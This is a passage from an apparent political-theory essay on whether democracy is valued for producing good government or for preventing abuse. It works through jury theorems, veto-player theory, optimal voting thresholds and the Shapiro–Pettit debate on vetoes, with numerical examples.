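| 101 | 45% | 16% |

The last row shows that the theorem also applies in reverse. If each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, a majority is even more likely to be wrong, and a country would do better to let one randomly chosen voter decide.

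Correlated errors do damage even when voters are competent on average. Suppose that all 101 voters read the same newspapers. The newspapers are accurate on three questions out of four, and each voter has a 65 per cent chance of being right on those. They mislead everyone on the fourth, where each voter's chance falls to 25 per cent. The average is still 55 per cent, but the majority is almost always right about the first three questions and almost always wrong about the fourth, so it is right about 75 per cent of the time. Adding a million more readers of the same newspapers wouldn't help. If the newspapers instead mislead on six questions out of ten, and voters are right 35 per cent of the time on those and 85 per cent of the time on the rest, each voter still averages 55 per cent but the majority is right only about 40 per cent of the time.

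The political theorist Hélène Landemore tries to avoid assuming that people judge independently. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she argues that large groups do well because their members think differently from one another, which helps both when they deliberate and when they vote.

To argue for deliberation, Landemore draws on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page about people solving a problem together, each starting from the best solution found so far. The most able individuals often think alike and get stuck at the same point. A varied group keeps going if, for every solution short of the best, at least one member can see an improvement. Landemore illustrates this with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a juror who grew up in a slum undermines the prosecution's story because he knows how people hold a switchblade. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem, once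 correctly stated, follows almost trivially from its assumptions. If so, it describes how diversity can help but gives little evidence that it usually does.

For voting, Landemore uses an identity that Page calls the diversity prediction theorem:

the group's squared error = the members' average squared error − the variance of their guesses

Suppose a town will need 100 hospital beds, and three officials guess 70, 100 and 160. Their average guess is 110, so the group's squared error is 10² = 100. The individual squared errors are 900, 0 and 3,600, which average 1,500. The guesses differ from 110 by 40, 10 and 50, and the average of those squared differences, the variance, is 1,400. Subtracting the variance from the average individual error gives the group's squared error of 100. If all three had guessed 160, the variance would be zero, and the group's squared error would be 3,600, the same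 as each official's.

The group beat its average member easily but lost to the second official, who got the answer exactly right. The identity therefore can't show that a crowd does better than its best expert. Landemore replies that nobody knows in advance who the best expert will be. Political problems are too varied and unpredictable for any fixed group to be wisest about all of them, and the simplest way to get many perspectives is to include many people. This argument is more persuasive for a legislature, which will face ten years of unforeseeable problems, than for a committee on bridge safety.

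### Better citizens, and citizens who serve each other

John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), agreed that government is only a means. He thought that good government depends above all on the qualities of the people in the society. Rules of evidence, for example, don't produce justice where witnesses lie and judges take bribes. He therefore proposed judging a government by how far it improves its people, morally, intellectually and in their capacity for action, and by how well its machinery uses the good qualities they already have.

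Mill used these tests to argue against the common saying that a good despot would make the best ruler, if a country could be sure of getting one. A good despot might do well on the second test but would fail the first, because people who never decide anything about their common life have no reason to think about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, participation is supposed to help because people who make decisions together must listen and justify themselves to others, and some come to care about the common good. This is more plausible for a juror, who spends days arguing over evidence, than for someone who votes for a few minutes every few years. Mill praised jury service and parish offices as schools of public spirit.

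If democracy is valuable only for its effects, another system might produce the same effects more efficiently. Bagg observes that supporters of the "China model" offer it as a more efficient route to growth, environmental protection or redistribution. The philosopher Zsolt Kapelner (2021), in *Ruling together*, resists this by arguing that democracy also has *service value*. In a modern society people depend heavily on strangers, and their laws shape one another's lives. Democratic citizens write those laws for each other, so each acts for the good of the rest. A wise autocrat could give people just laws to live under side by side, but the citizens would not have established justice *for one another*.

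Kapelner's view is only partly promotional. It centers on active benevolence and has little to do with guarding against tyrants, but it locates the value in the relationship between citizens, whether or not that relationship brings them better clinics. He also concedes that emergencies can outweigh this value.

### Voters who know very little

Surveys have long found that many citizens can't name their representatives or describe their parties' policies. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan divides people into hobbits, who know and care little about politics, hooligans, who follow it like fans of a team, and vulcans, who weigh evidence dispassionately. He thinks most voters are hobbits or hooligans, and he defends *epistocracy*, which gives more political power to people who know more. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), the political scientists Christopher Achen and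 Larry Bartels argue that even well-informed Americans vote mainly by group loyalty. They also find that voters punish governments for droughts, floods and, in 1916, shark attacks off New Jersey, although other researchers have challenged the shark result.

Ignorance alone does little to weaken the argument from knowledge. If 90 of our 101 voters toss a coin and the other 11 know the answer, the coin-tossers' votes roughly cancel out and the majority is right about 88 per cent of the time. But if the 90 share a mild bias, so that each is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right less than a quarter of the time. The more serious objection is therefore that voters tend to err in the same direction. Brennan believes that they do, particularly in economics.

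Experts can share a bias too. McGuire notes that "Vulcans" was also the nickname of George W. Bush's foreign policy advisers, who helped bring about the invasion of Iraq while crowds of supposed hobbits protested against it. Brennan therefore needs evidence about how his better-informed voters would decide, as well as evidence that other voters know little, although one episode doesn't show that crowds judge wars better than advisers do.

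In *Demopolis*, Ober replies to Achen and Bartels that they focus on whether elections track the preferences of individuals and groups, and almost entirely on American voters. He asks instead whether citizens can pursue common interests, and the Athenians he describes did much more than vote. But this reply works better for Athens than for modern democracies, where most citizens do little except vote. The criticism applies less to Barber, because he treats representatives as trustees who must use their own judgment. A state can run good hospitals even if its voters couldn't, as long as they can tell when the hospitals are bad, but most of the capacity then belongs to the officials.

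Mill worried enough about ignorance to propose extra votes for educated people, which puts him closer to Brennan than to Landemore on this point. He still wanted nearly everyone to have some vote, because he thought exclusion would keep people ignorant. Brennan can fairly ask why several generations of mass suffrage haven't taught voters more. Voter ignorance is also a problem for Kapelner's argument, though less directly. Someone who votes for a harmful law without thinking about it has taken part in ruling, but it is hard to see how she has served her neighbours.

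### Voting cycles and disagreement about the good

Riker's voting cycles are another problem. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a group may have no single will for its government to carry out, and whoever sets the order of the votes may hold "the people's capacity to do things." Condorcet described such cycles in the same book as his jury theorem.

The theorem partly resolves the problem of cycles. Suppose three policies have a true order from best to worst, and voters are trying to find it. If each voter is more likely than not to recognise the better of any two, and their errors are independent, the majority in a large electorate will almost certainly get each comparison right, and a correct ranking can't contain a cycle. Christian List and Robert Goodin showed in 2001 that, with several options, voters don't need to be right half the time, as long as each is more likely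 to choose the best option than any other single option. Cycles remain a danger when people vote for their interests or values, because then they have no common answer to find.

Many political questions are of that kind. Scientists may be able to establish which quarantine would save more lives, but not how many jobs are worth losing to save those lives. Elster refused to define good outcomes for this reason. Epistemic arguments such as Condorcet's and Landemore's are of little use on a question unless some answers to it are better than others, independently of what people decide.

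Ober avoids the problem by requiring less agreement. He imagines the founders of a state called Demopolis, who have different values but all want to be secure, prosperous and free of a tyrant. They agree on rules for making decisions and leave hard moral questions, such as how to distribute wealth, until later. This is a promotional version of the argument that people agree more easily about abuse, with security and prosperity added to the things they can agree on. The addition seems reasonable as long as the founders don't have to decide how much of one goal to give up for another.

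Kapelner has more trouble here, because his citizens are supposed to rule *justly* together, and they disagree about justice. A religious minority that loses every vote lives under the majority's idea of what is good for the minority, and may not feel that the majority is serving it. He sets aside the problem of persistent minorities, so it is unclear how much of the relationship he values survives when the same people always lose.

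### Is preventing abuse just one part of good government?

Preventing abuse could be seen as part of producing good government, since ministers who jail their opponents are governing badly. Most of the thinkers who emphasize good government also care about preventing abuse. Hamilton listed the security of liberty among the purposes of an energetic executive, and Ober's founders want to avoid tyranny as well as to prosper. Mill thought people's rights were safe only when they were able and willing to stand up for them. Barber could answer his reviewers that a state devoted to well-being must avoid tyranny because tyranny is terrible for people's well-being.

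This is correct as a claim about value if "good government" covers everything that rulers do to people. But that definition does little to favor the promotional conception, because a preventive thinker can just as easily count neglect as a kind of misrule, which makes running good hospitals a special case of prevention. The wider definition also makes the promotional conception harder to test. A finding that democracies pass no wiser laws than autocracies would no longer count heavily against it, because its defenders could point to the tyrants that democracies had removed.

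Much of the dispute would remain even if preventing abuse were counted as part of good government. People willing to weigh clinics against tyranny can still disagree about how many clinics would justify a slightly higher risk of dictatorship. Others would refuse any such trade. Shklar allowed cruelty only to prevent greater cruelty, so on her view no number of clinics could justify it. Calling freedom from cruelty one component of good government would hide that refusal. Kolodny's objection to social inferiority would also remain, since it applies even to a ruler who governs perfectly.

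The two sides would still design institutions differently. If officials are honest but fallible, it makes sense to give each branch the work it does best and encourage the branches to cooperate. If some officials may be trying to stay in power permanently, the branches need to be able to resist each other, even if that slows government down. This is the core of Urbina and Recabarren's objection to Barber, since even a designer who cares only about people's well-being has to decide what kind of officials to expect.

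Ober gives a historical reason for dealing with tyranny first. The Athenian and American founders concentrated on preventing tyranny from returning and left the creation of a fully just society to their successors. He contrasts them with the French, Russian and Chinese revolutionaries, who tried to build a just or virtuous society at once. The comparison supports putting prevention first, although the revolutions differed in many other ways. But Ober acknowledges that the Americans also put off the question of slavery, which their constitution protected. Enslaved people continued to live under the same kind of arbitrary power that the founders were supposed to have dealt with first.

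## How a veto works and when it is worth its cost

Hamilton expected the president's veto to stop enough bad laws to make up for losing a few good ones. To check a claim like this, we need to know which decisions are still possible when someone has a veto, and whether the veto prevents more harm than good.

### Which changes everyone will accept

The political scientist George Tsebelis developed the best-known theory of how vetoes affect a government's options. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), he calls a person or body a *veto player* if it has to agree before the status quo can change. Each veto player has an *ideal point*, the policy it would choose if it could decide alone, and prefers whichever of two policies is closer to that point.

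Suppose the law allows no workplace closures during an epidemic. The health minister would like to close workplaces for 60 days and the finance minister for 20. The health minister prefers any closure shorter than 120 days to none, because it is closer to 60 than zero is. Likewise, the finance minister prefers any closure shorter than 40 days to none. If both have to agree, they can settle on any closure shorter than 40 days. Tsebelis calls the set of changes that can replace the status quo its *winset*. The table adds one veto player at a time.

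| Veto player added | Ideal closure | Closures that everyone so far prefers to none |
|---|---|---|
| Health minister | 60 days | Under 120 days |
| Finance minister | 20 days | Under 40 days |
| Interior minister | 40 days | Under 40 days |
| Trade minister | 10 days | Under 20 days |
| Justice minister | 0 days | None |

If the status quo and the other players' preferences stay fixed, adding a veto player can only shrink the winset or leave it the same, because a change still has to satisfy everyone who already had a veto. The winset stays the same when the interior minister joins, because her ideal point lies between those of her two colleagues. Tsebelis calls such a player *absorbed*.

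Most policies have more than one dimension. Ministers might also disagree about how much to compensate employers, for example. With two dimensions, we can plot each policy as a point on a map. The policies that a player prefers to the status quo fill a circle centred on the player's ideal point, with the status quo on its edge. The winset is the area where all the players' circles overlap.

Absorption still works on this map. Suppose three veto players, whose ideal points form a triangle, all prefer some policy X to the status quo. A straight line halfway between X and the status quo, at right angles to the segment joining them, separates the ideal points of players who prefer X from those of players who prefer the status quo. All three corners of the triangle are on X's side of the line, so everything inside the triangle is too. A fourth player whose ideal point is inside the triangle therefore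 also prefers X, so giving her a veto blocks no change that the other three would accept.

Counting vetoes is a poor way to measure how much they restrain a government. For example, a French president who belongs to the parliamentary majority adds no further constraint, while one from the opposing side can block the government's decrees.

Many veto players are groups, and their internal rules also matter. When any three of five equal parties can pass a law, no single party has a veto. But if three of them form a lasting coalition, each of the three can block any law, even though the constitution hasn't changed. Low attendance can also make blocking easier. Some votes in the European Parliament require a majority of all members, present or not, so if a third are away, three quarters of the rest must vote in favour.

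The outcome also depends on who makes the proposal. If the health minister makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, she will propose just under 40 days, which the finance minister barely prefers to nothing. If the finance minister makes it, he will get his 20 days. A veto protects its holder from becoming worse off, but most of the gains go to whoever writes the proposal. Tsebelis concludes that the American Congress has more influence over legislation than the president does. His later book, *Veto Players* (2002), traces the idea to the Roman historian Livy, who wrote that there could be no fair administration while the tribunes' opponents held executive power and the tribunes had "only the right of protesting by their veto".

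A small winset makes large changes impossible, which Tsebelis calls *policy stability*. He found that European countries with few veto players passed significant laws on working time and conditions more often than countries with many. But he doesn't claim that stability is good or bad, since that depends on what is being kept stable. On his account, having many veto players helps keep budget deficits high in Italy and low in Switzerland, because each country was already used to deficits at that level.

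Vetoes can also shift power elsewhere. Tsebelis expects judges and civil servants to act more independently when legislators can't agree to overrule them. He also expects deadlock to bring down governments in parliamentary systems and sometimes to lead to military rule in presidential ones. Someone who wants vetoes to prevent abuse therefore has to ask who will act when the government can't, and whether anyone can stop them from abusing their power.

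### The price of agreement

Tsebelis's theory explains how vetoes restrict change, but not how much they should restrict it. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock tried to answer that question in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", they imagine a person choosing a voting rule before she knows which side she will be on in future votes. She expects two kinds of cost, and both depend on how many people have to agree.

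*External costs* are the harm she expects from decisions that other people make against her interests. They are highest if any one person can commit the whole group, as in Buchanan and Tullock's example of a town where anyone can order repairs to his own street and charge them to all the taxpayers. They fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and reach zero when it requires everyone, because she can then block whatever would hurt her.

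*Decision-making costs* are the time and effort of reaching agreement. As more people must agree, these costs rise slowly at first, because if one person demands too much, the others can turn to someone else. They rise steeply near unanimity, because everyone's consent becomes indispensable and each person can hold out for most of the benefit. Buchanan and Tullock also count the lost value of agreements that people never reach, which is how their theory accounts for wrongful inaction.

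The best rule minimises the sum of the two costs. Suppose, for example, that when a share *p* of the group has to agree, external costs are 100(1 − *p*)² and decision-making costs are 50*p*².

| Share that must agree | External costs | Decision-making costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 67% | 11.1 | 22.2 | 33.3 |
| 80% | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The total is lowest when two thirds have to agree. If harmful decisions did four times as much damage, making external costs 400(1 − *p*)², the best share would rise to eight ninths. This is why Buchanan and Tullock want stricter rules for decisions that could take away people's property or other rights than for ordinary public services. They see nothing special about a simple majority, and remark that 51 per cent doesn't seem much better than 49.

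Both cost curves in this example get steadily steeper as they rise, which guarantees a single lowest total. Nguyen (2024), in *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority*, points out that real curves may have other shapes. External costs could stay high until almost everyone has to agree, as Buchanan and Tullock expected where a vote could confiscate property. Bargaining costs could rise quickly and then level off, if hesitant voters become easier to persuade once many others have agreed. The total is then highest at a middle threshold and lowest at one of the extremes. The two costs could also offset each other exactly, so that every threshold is equally good and people need some other reason to choose one.

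At the low end of Buchanan and Tullock's scale, any one person can commit everybody, which they considered much worse than private choice. Nguyen misreads an optimum there as a case for leaving the matter to private choice. His objection is otherwise sound, because without measurements of the two costs, the theory can't show whether a country should require 60 per cent agreement or 70. It is more useful for comparing decisions, since it gives a reason to require more agreement for a power to confiscate buildings than for a power to inspect them.

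A second chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, argues that if bargaining took no time or effort, everyone would choose to require unanimous consent. Worthwhile proposals would still pass, because those who gained could compensate those who lost. For example, residents who suffer from a factory's smoke could pay part of the cost of cleaning it up. A veto would then affect only how much compensation is paid. But in the first week of an epidemic nobody has time to negotiate compensation, so a veto is more likely to block the proposal altogether.

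Two assumptions limit the theory. Buchanan and Tullock admit that it has little relevance to a society with permanent, predictable coalitions, where people know in advance who will lose. They also assume that someone who can veto everything is safe from other people's decisions, although another person's veto could block a quarantine that would save her life. The political scientist Douglas Rae later based a critique of government by consent on this kind of case.

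### When both mistakes count

Rae had earlier found a reason to think that simple majorities *are* special. In *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, he asked how many members of a community should have to agree before it imposes a policy. The group can disappoint a member by doing something she opposes or by failing to do something she supports. Rae assumed that each member is as likely to support a proposal as to oppose it, independently of the others, and looked for the rule that disappoints her least often. Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that simple majority rule does this, and that it is the only rule that does if the group has an odd number of members.

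If Anna sits on a committee of five, the other four members can vote in 16 equally likely ways. None of them votes yes in 1 of the 16, one does in 4, two do in 6, three do in 4, and all four do in 1. If a proposal needs three votes, Anna suffers an unwanted action when she opposes it and at least three of the others support it, which has a probability of 1/2 × 5/16 = 5/32. She suffers an unwanted failure to act when she supports the proposal and at most one of the others does, which also has a probability of 1/2 × 5/16 = 5/32. The same method works for every voting rule.

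| Votes needed | Chance of an unwanted action | Chance of an unwanted failure to act | Chance of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15/32 | 0 | 15/32 |
| 2 | 11/32 | 1/32 | 12/32 |
| 3 | 5/32 | 5/32 | 10/32 |
| 4 | 1/32 | 11/32 | 12/32 |
| 5 | 0 | 15/32 | 15/32 |

Three votes give Anna the lowest chance of disappointment. Unanimity is as bad for her as letting any single member decide.

This treats the two disappointments as equally bad. Suppose instead that an unwanted action costs Anna *k* times as much as an unwanted failure to act. Multiplying the chances of an unwanted action by *k* and leaving out the common factor of 1/32, her expected costs are:

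- three votes: 5*k* + 5
- four votes: *k* + 11
- five votes: 15

Four votes beat three when *k* + 11 < 5*k* + 5, which means when *k* is above 1.5. Five votes beat four when 15 < *k* + 11, which means when *k* is above 4. So three votes are best for *k* below 1.5, four for *k* between 1.5 and 4, and unanimity for *k* above 4. (If *k* fell below 2/3, so that failing to act was clearly the worse mistake, even three votes would be too many. Two would be best for *k* between 1/4 and 2/3, and one for *k* below 1/4.)

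We can get these numbers more quickly by noting that raising the requirement from three votes to four makes a difference only when exactly three members support a proposal. The change then disappoints those three and spares the other two an unwanted action, so it is worthwhile if 2*k* > 3. In a group of *N* members, raising the requirement from *m* votes to *m* + 1 is worthwhile if *k* is greater than *m*/(*N* − *m*). So a two-thirds rule in a large assembly makes sense if unwanted actions are about twice as bad as unwanted failures to act. The United States Senate needs 60 of its 100 votes to end a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a bill by prolonging debate, and that corresponds to a ratio of just under 1.5.

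Preventive thinkers can therefore accept Rae's reasoning and still want supermajorities, as long as they think that taking an unwanted action is worse than failing to take a wanted one. But they have to say how much worse, and the answer will differ between a power to detain people and a power to buy vaccines.

The calculation also assumes that everyone who opposes a proposal has the same amount at stake. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, show that other rules can be better for everyone when members' preferences are correlated. A tendency to vote alike wouldn't by itself change the result for the committee of five, because the quicker argument doesn't assume that members vote independently. The result can change if the way the votes split is related to how strongly people feel. If the proposals that pass by three votes to two tend to be those that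 make the two opponents lose their homes, the committee should require more than three votes.

### Approvals in series and in parallel

In Rae's committee, everyone knows what she wants and nobody is mistaken. In practice, a veto holder may mistakenly block a good proposal or let a bad one through. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, studied how such errors combine in organisations. In what they call a *hierarchy*, a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, so each reviewer has a veto. In a *polyarchy*, a project goes ahead if any reviewer approves it. Several people who can each act without the others' consent form a polyarchy, even if nobody designed it.

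If each of *n* reviewers independently approves a proposal with probability *p*, the proposal passes with probability *pⁿ* if all must approve it (reviewers in series) and 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* if one approval is enough (reviewers in parallel). *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) also considers committees that require *m* approvals out of *n*. We can calculate such a committee's chance of approving a proposal with the same kind of sum we used for the 101 voters in the example of Condorcet's theorem.

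Suppose that each reviewer passes 90 per cent of good proposals and 30 per cent of bad ones.

| Arrangement | Good proposals passed | Bad proposals passed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 30% |
| Three reviewers, each with a veto | 72.9% | 2.7% |
| Three reviewers, two must approve | 97.2% | 21.6% |
| Three reviewers, any one can approve | 99.9% | 65.7% |

Three vetoes stop nearly all the bad proposals, but also more than a quarter of the good ones. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are bad, a single reviewer passes 810 good ones and 30 bad ones, while three veto holders pass about 656 good ones and 2.7 bad ones. The two extra vetoes prevent 27.3 bad decisions and lose 153.9 good ones. They are worth having if a bad decision does more than about 5.6 times (153.9/27.3) as much harm as a good one does good.

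This ratio depends heavily on how common bad proposals are. If half of all proposals are bad, three vetoes beat one when a bad decision does more than 0.63 times as much harm as a good decision does good. If only one in a hundred is bad, the harm has to be more than 62 times the benefit. Losing a few good laws, as Hamilton was willing to do, could therefore matter little in a legislature full of factional schemes but a lot in one that mostly does sensible work.

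How harmful bad decisions must be to justify vetoes also depends on the alternative. Requiring two approvals out of three is better than using a single reviewer, because it passes more good proposals and fewer bad ones. Three vetoes do better than this panel only if a bad decision does more than about 11.6 times as much harm as a good one does good. Someone who compares three vetoes only with a single unchecked official will therefore exaggerate the case for vetoes. If a bad decision does more than 243 times as much harm, the group should reject everything without review, because the 2.7 per cent of bad proposals that get past three vetoes would do more harm than all the approved good ones do good.

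Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, thought the conditions favouring parallel approval were more plausible. They had economic projects in mind, where a bad investment usually loses a limited amount of money. Their judgement doesn't carry over easily to a power to imprison people, although they expected their approach to apply to political decisions too.

Vetoes also take time. If three veto holders review a proposal in turn, stopping at the first rejection, they carry out an average of about 2.6 reviews per proposal in this example. With parallel approval, where one approval is enough, the average is about 1.2 because most proposals pass the first review. Having all three veto holders review a proposal at the same time would be faster than having them review it in turn, but would always take three reviews. During an epidemic, the time saved might justify the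 extra reviews.

More complicated arrangements can reduce both kinds of error. A proposal might, for instance, go to two separate pairs of reviewers and pass if both members of either pair approve it. In our example, this lets through 96.4 per cent of good proposals and 17.2 per cent of bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz show that an organisation can get arbitrarily close to perfect decisions by adding enough such layers, limited only by the cost of reviewing.

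Giving each reviewer a veto also ignores any differences in their skill. Shapley and Grofman find in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* that when two options are equally likely to be right and people judge independently, a group should weight each person's vote by the logarithm of her odds of being right. Someone who is right nine times in ten then gets more than five times the weight of someone who is right six times in ten.

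So far we have assumed that reviewers vote only on their own judgment. But a veto holder's vote matters only when everyone else has approved, and she can learn something from their approval. In our example, the odds that a proposal is good start at 9 to 1. Each approval by a colleague multiplies them by 3 (90 per cent divided by 30), so two approvals raise them to 81 to 1. The third reviewer's own doubts divide them by 7 (70 per cent divided by 10), which leaves them at more than 11 to 1. If a bad decision does eight times as much harm as a good one does good, she should approve the proposal despite her doubts. But if her colleagues reason in the same way, she can no longer learn much from their approvals. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002) prove a general version of this result for groups whose members want the same thing. Under a qualified majority rule, voting on their own information is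 rational for them only if no other such rule would serve the group better. So if a country has too many vetoes, conscientious veto holders have a reason not to use them.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Extra vetoes reduce errors only if the reviewers' errors differ. Suppose that all three reviewers rely on the same briefing and always reach the same conclusion. Together they pass 90 per cent of good proposals and 30 per cent of bad ones, just as a single reviewer would, so the second and third reviews add expense without stopping any more bad proposals.

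Partial copying has a milder effect. If the reviewers share one judgment half the time and judge independently the other half, they pass 81.5 per cent of good proposals and 16.4 per cent of bad ones. The vetoes block half as many proposals, good and bad alike, as they would with full independence, so the critical ratio of harm to benefit is still 5.6. But they achieve half as much for the same salaries and delay.

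Extra vetoes work worst when reviewers make the same errors about bad proposals but independent errors about good ones. This could easily happen when someone is trying to deceive them. A minister who wants emergency powers for use against his opponents can give every committee the same false figures, whereas each committee might misunderstand an honest minister's proposal in a different way. If the three reviewers judge bad proposals identically and good ones independently, they still pass 30 per cent of the bad ones but only 72.9 per cent of the good ones, so the extra vetoes make things worse however harmful the bad proposals are.

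Reviewers who talk to each other can catch mistakes, but they can also spread them. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, warns of a "mutual contamination of information" when people pass on their judgments imperfectly, and doubts that any number of people could make an organisation's decisions perfect, even if they worked for nothing. Reviewers can limit the problem by recording their own judgments before they hear anyone else's, but this won't help if they all started from the minister's figures. A legislature would then gain more from one reviewer who collects her own data from hospitals than from several more committees that read the same briefing.

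## Whom a veto protects

A veto can stop only people who need permission. Suppose that during the epidemic a cannery owner orders feverish employees to keep coming to work and dismisses anyone who stays at home. He needs nobody's approval to do this, but the legislature needs approval to forbid it, so anyone with a veto over new laws can let him continue. If a senator who owns shares in the cannery blocked the law, the calculations about reviewers would count it only as one more good proposal lost. They would leave out the senator's shares and the fact that the loss falls on the workers.

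The main objection to relying on vetoes is that they restrain collective action but do not stop abuse that already exists or that private people commit without asking the state. This should trouble preventive thinkers in particular, because they want democracy to protect people like the workers from those with power over them.

### Nobody can consent to every rule

Douglas Rae, whose committee calculation favoured simple majorities, later turned this objection into an argument about logic. Rae (1975), in *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, criticises the ideal of a government that acts only with everyone's consent, which he follows from the English philosopher John Locke to Buchanan and Tullock. He concludes that consensual decision is "logically unattainable". The reasoning goes roughly like this:

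1. On any question that law could settle, the law forbids an act, requires it or permits it. A legislature that does nothing still leaves one of these rules in force.
2. Only one rule can be in force at a time. People may find a compromise, but a compromise is one more rule that excludes the others.
3. People disagree about which rule they want.
4. So whichever rule is in force, somebody lives under it without having agreed to it.

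Giving every citizen a veto over new laws doesn't help the cannery workers, who never agreed to the old ones. If any existing law lapsed as soon as one person objected to it, the workers could strike down the property laws that give the owner control of the cannery, but whoever had the most guards would control it next. Rae distinguishes power over others based on public rules, such as ownership, from power based on plain coercion, and a universal veto removes neither. He remarks in a footnote that a rule of unanimous consent would entitle him to keep his twenty-seventh fur coat rather than feed someone else's sick child.

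Buchanan and Tullock saw part of the problem. In *The Rule of Unanimity* they treat a failure to act together as a failure to remove an external cost, and in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* they describe soot from a neighbour's chimney and an unwanted tax as costs of the same kind. In the bargaining they relied on, workers might pay a cannery's owner to let them stay at home. But if the law already gave them that right, the owner would have to pay them to come in. A universal veto protects whatever each person starts with, so it is worth far more to the cannery's owner than to someone who lives on its wages.

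Rae's argument refutes the claim that enough vetoes could free everyone from other people's power. But it does not especially support majority rule, since people who lose a vote also live under rules they rejected.

### The advantage of being there already

Supermajority rules and vetoes give an advantage to whatever policy is already in force, which is called *status quo bias*. *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* (Munger and Vanberg 2021) explains this with an example of five voters who need a two-thirds majority to replace a policy. If three want to replace it and two want to keep it, the policy stays. If all five change their minds, the policy still stays. Simple majority rule has no such bias. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, between two options, it is the only rule that treats the options alike, treats the voters alike and lets one changed vote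 break a tie.

Munger and Vanberg take the complaint seriously, but they answer that anyone who calls the status quo illegitimate needs a "measuring stick" for legitimacy that doesn't depend on what people agree to. Buchanan doubted that one existed. This is a fair challenge to someone who assumes that change usually improves things, but preventive thinkers can answer it more easily because they already have a rough standard of abuse. Shklar could call slavery cruel whether or not slaveholders agreed. People who think nobody can judge the status quo still need a reason for making it the default.

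Munger and Vanberg also cite the political scientist Barry Weingast, who observed that some limits on government, such as freedom of assembly, benefit everyone, while others come from pacts. In a pact, a powerful group demands special protection as a condition of joining, and the rest accept because they fear having no democracy otherwise.

### Shapiro against Pettit

Philip Pettit and the Yale political theorist Ian Shapiro both want institutions that reduce domination, but they disagree about whether vetoes help. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) takes the idea of domination from the Romans, who used the word *dominatio* for the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master. On his view, a slave with a kind master still suffers domination, because the master could interfere at any time. A state strong enough to restrain masters could also interfere with anyone, so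 Pettit wants citizens to have many ways of resisting it.

Shapiro thinks a capacity to interfere creates only the potential for domination, which becomes real when someone uses power illegitimately. The strongest child in a playground could hit anyone, but may instead protect smaller children from a bully. Shapiro also ranks cases by what people stand to lose. A wife who would be destitute after a divorce is in a worse position than one who would only lose millions, and he thinks Pettit's theory does little to account for the difference.

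These disagreements lead Shapiro to oppose multiplying vetoes. In a review of Shapiro's *Politics against Domination*, Vandamme (2016) explains this argument by contrasting *vertical* domination, by the state, with *horizontal* domination, by other citizens. Shapiro argues that republicans such as Pettit worry so much about vertical domination that they severely restrict governments and give powerful minorities a veto over attempts to reduce horizontal domination.

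Delay favours people who can wait. After Congress restricted banks' trading on their own account in 2010, Shapiro asked a partner at a large investment bank whether the firm would stay out of that business. The partner replied that it would take five years to know whether they could get rid of that part of the rules, and thought they probably could. An essay in Boston Review (2025) reports that studies find lobbying most effective when it aims to block change, as Shapiro's argument would predict. It also notes that fewer than 5 per cent of the bills introduced in Congress since the Second World War have become law. That figure is weaker evidence, because members introduce many bills that they don't expect to pass.

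Shapiro would rely instead on competition between parties, so that governments fear losing the next election and minorities can hope to join the next majority. He would give a right to delay decisions only to people whose basic interests, such as health or security, are at stake. He points out that Madison, near the end of his life, wrote that people who considered majority governments the worst kind could not remain within the republican faith. Alex Sager observes in his review of the book that Shapiro's defence of majorities is empirical. It depends partly on whether Shapiro is right that judges usually share the values of dominant groups and so do little for minorities.

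Pettit (2024), in *Dispersing Power within the State*, concedes that the United States suffers from gridlock, but thinks this is because it disperses power too radically. Australia disperses power moderately. Its members of parliament choose the prime minister and have to keep supporting the government or risk bringing it down, but the courts, the electoral commission, the central bank and the ombudsmen are independent. A lobby in Washington can sometimes kill a bill by persuading one legislator, whereas a lobby in Canberra has to win over a whole party or a minister, usually in public and with some argument about the common good. Pettit calls this explanation tentative, and a comparison of two countries can't establish it, because they differ in other ways too, such as Australia's compulsory voting.

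The reply narrows the disagreement between Shapiro and Pettit, since Shapiro also prefers parliamentary government, and many of the bodies Pettit praises inspect and hear complaints rather than block laws. But Australia also has a powerful upper house, a federal system and judicial review, all of which Shapiro criticises. If Australia's government works as well as Pettit thinks, these institutions need not paralyse a government.

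Watkins and Lemieux (2015), in *Compared to What?*, suggest a more useful approach to the dispute. Since every modern democracy has veto points, they ask what makes one veto point more democratic than another. Their criteria are whether it promotes transparency, the public interest, deliberation, participation and the protection of minorities. They judge that, by these criteria, courts that can strike down laws are modestly beneficial overall.

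### The tribunes and the Polish deputies

Rome had the best-known veto for the weak. According to tradition, indebted commoners walked out of the city in 494 BC and refused to fight until the patricians, the hereditary elite, let them elect tribunes. A tribune could forbid a magistrate's act, including the arrest of a citizen, and the commoners swore to kill anyone who harmed a tribune. This gave a debtor real protection against a consul who wanted to flog him. Pettit compares the tribunes to ombudsmen.

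The tribunes could not cancel a debtor's debt with a veto. Livy says that in the 370s BC two tribunes, Licinius and Sextius, proposed laws on debt, land and the consulship, and that the patricians got other tribunes to veto the proposals. The complaint that Tsebelis quotes, about having only the right to protest, comes from this dispute. Licinius and Sextius retaliated by vetoing the election of magistrates year after year, and in 367 the patricians gave way. Historians doubt the details, but the tactic makes sense. A veto can force powerful people to bargain if it blocks something they need to renew, such as an election or a budget, whereas a veto over new laws can only preserve what exists.

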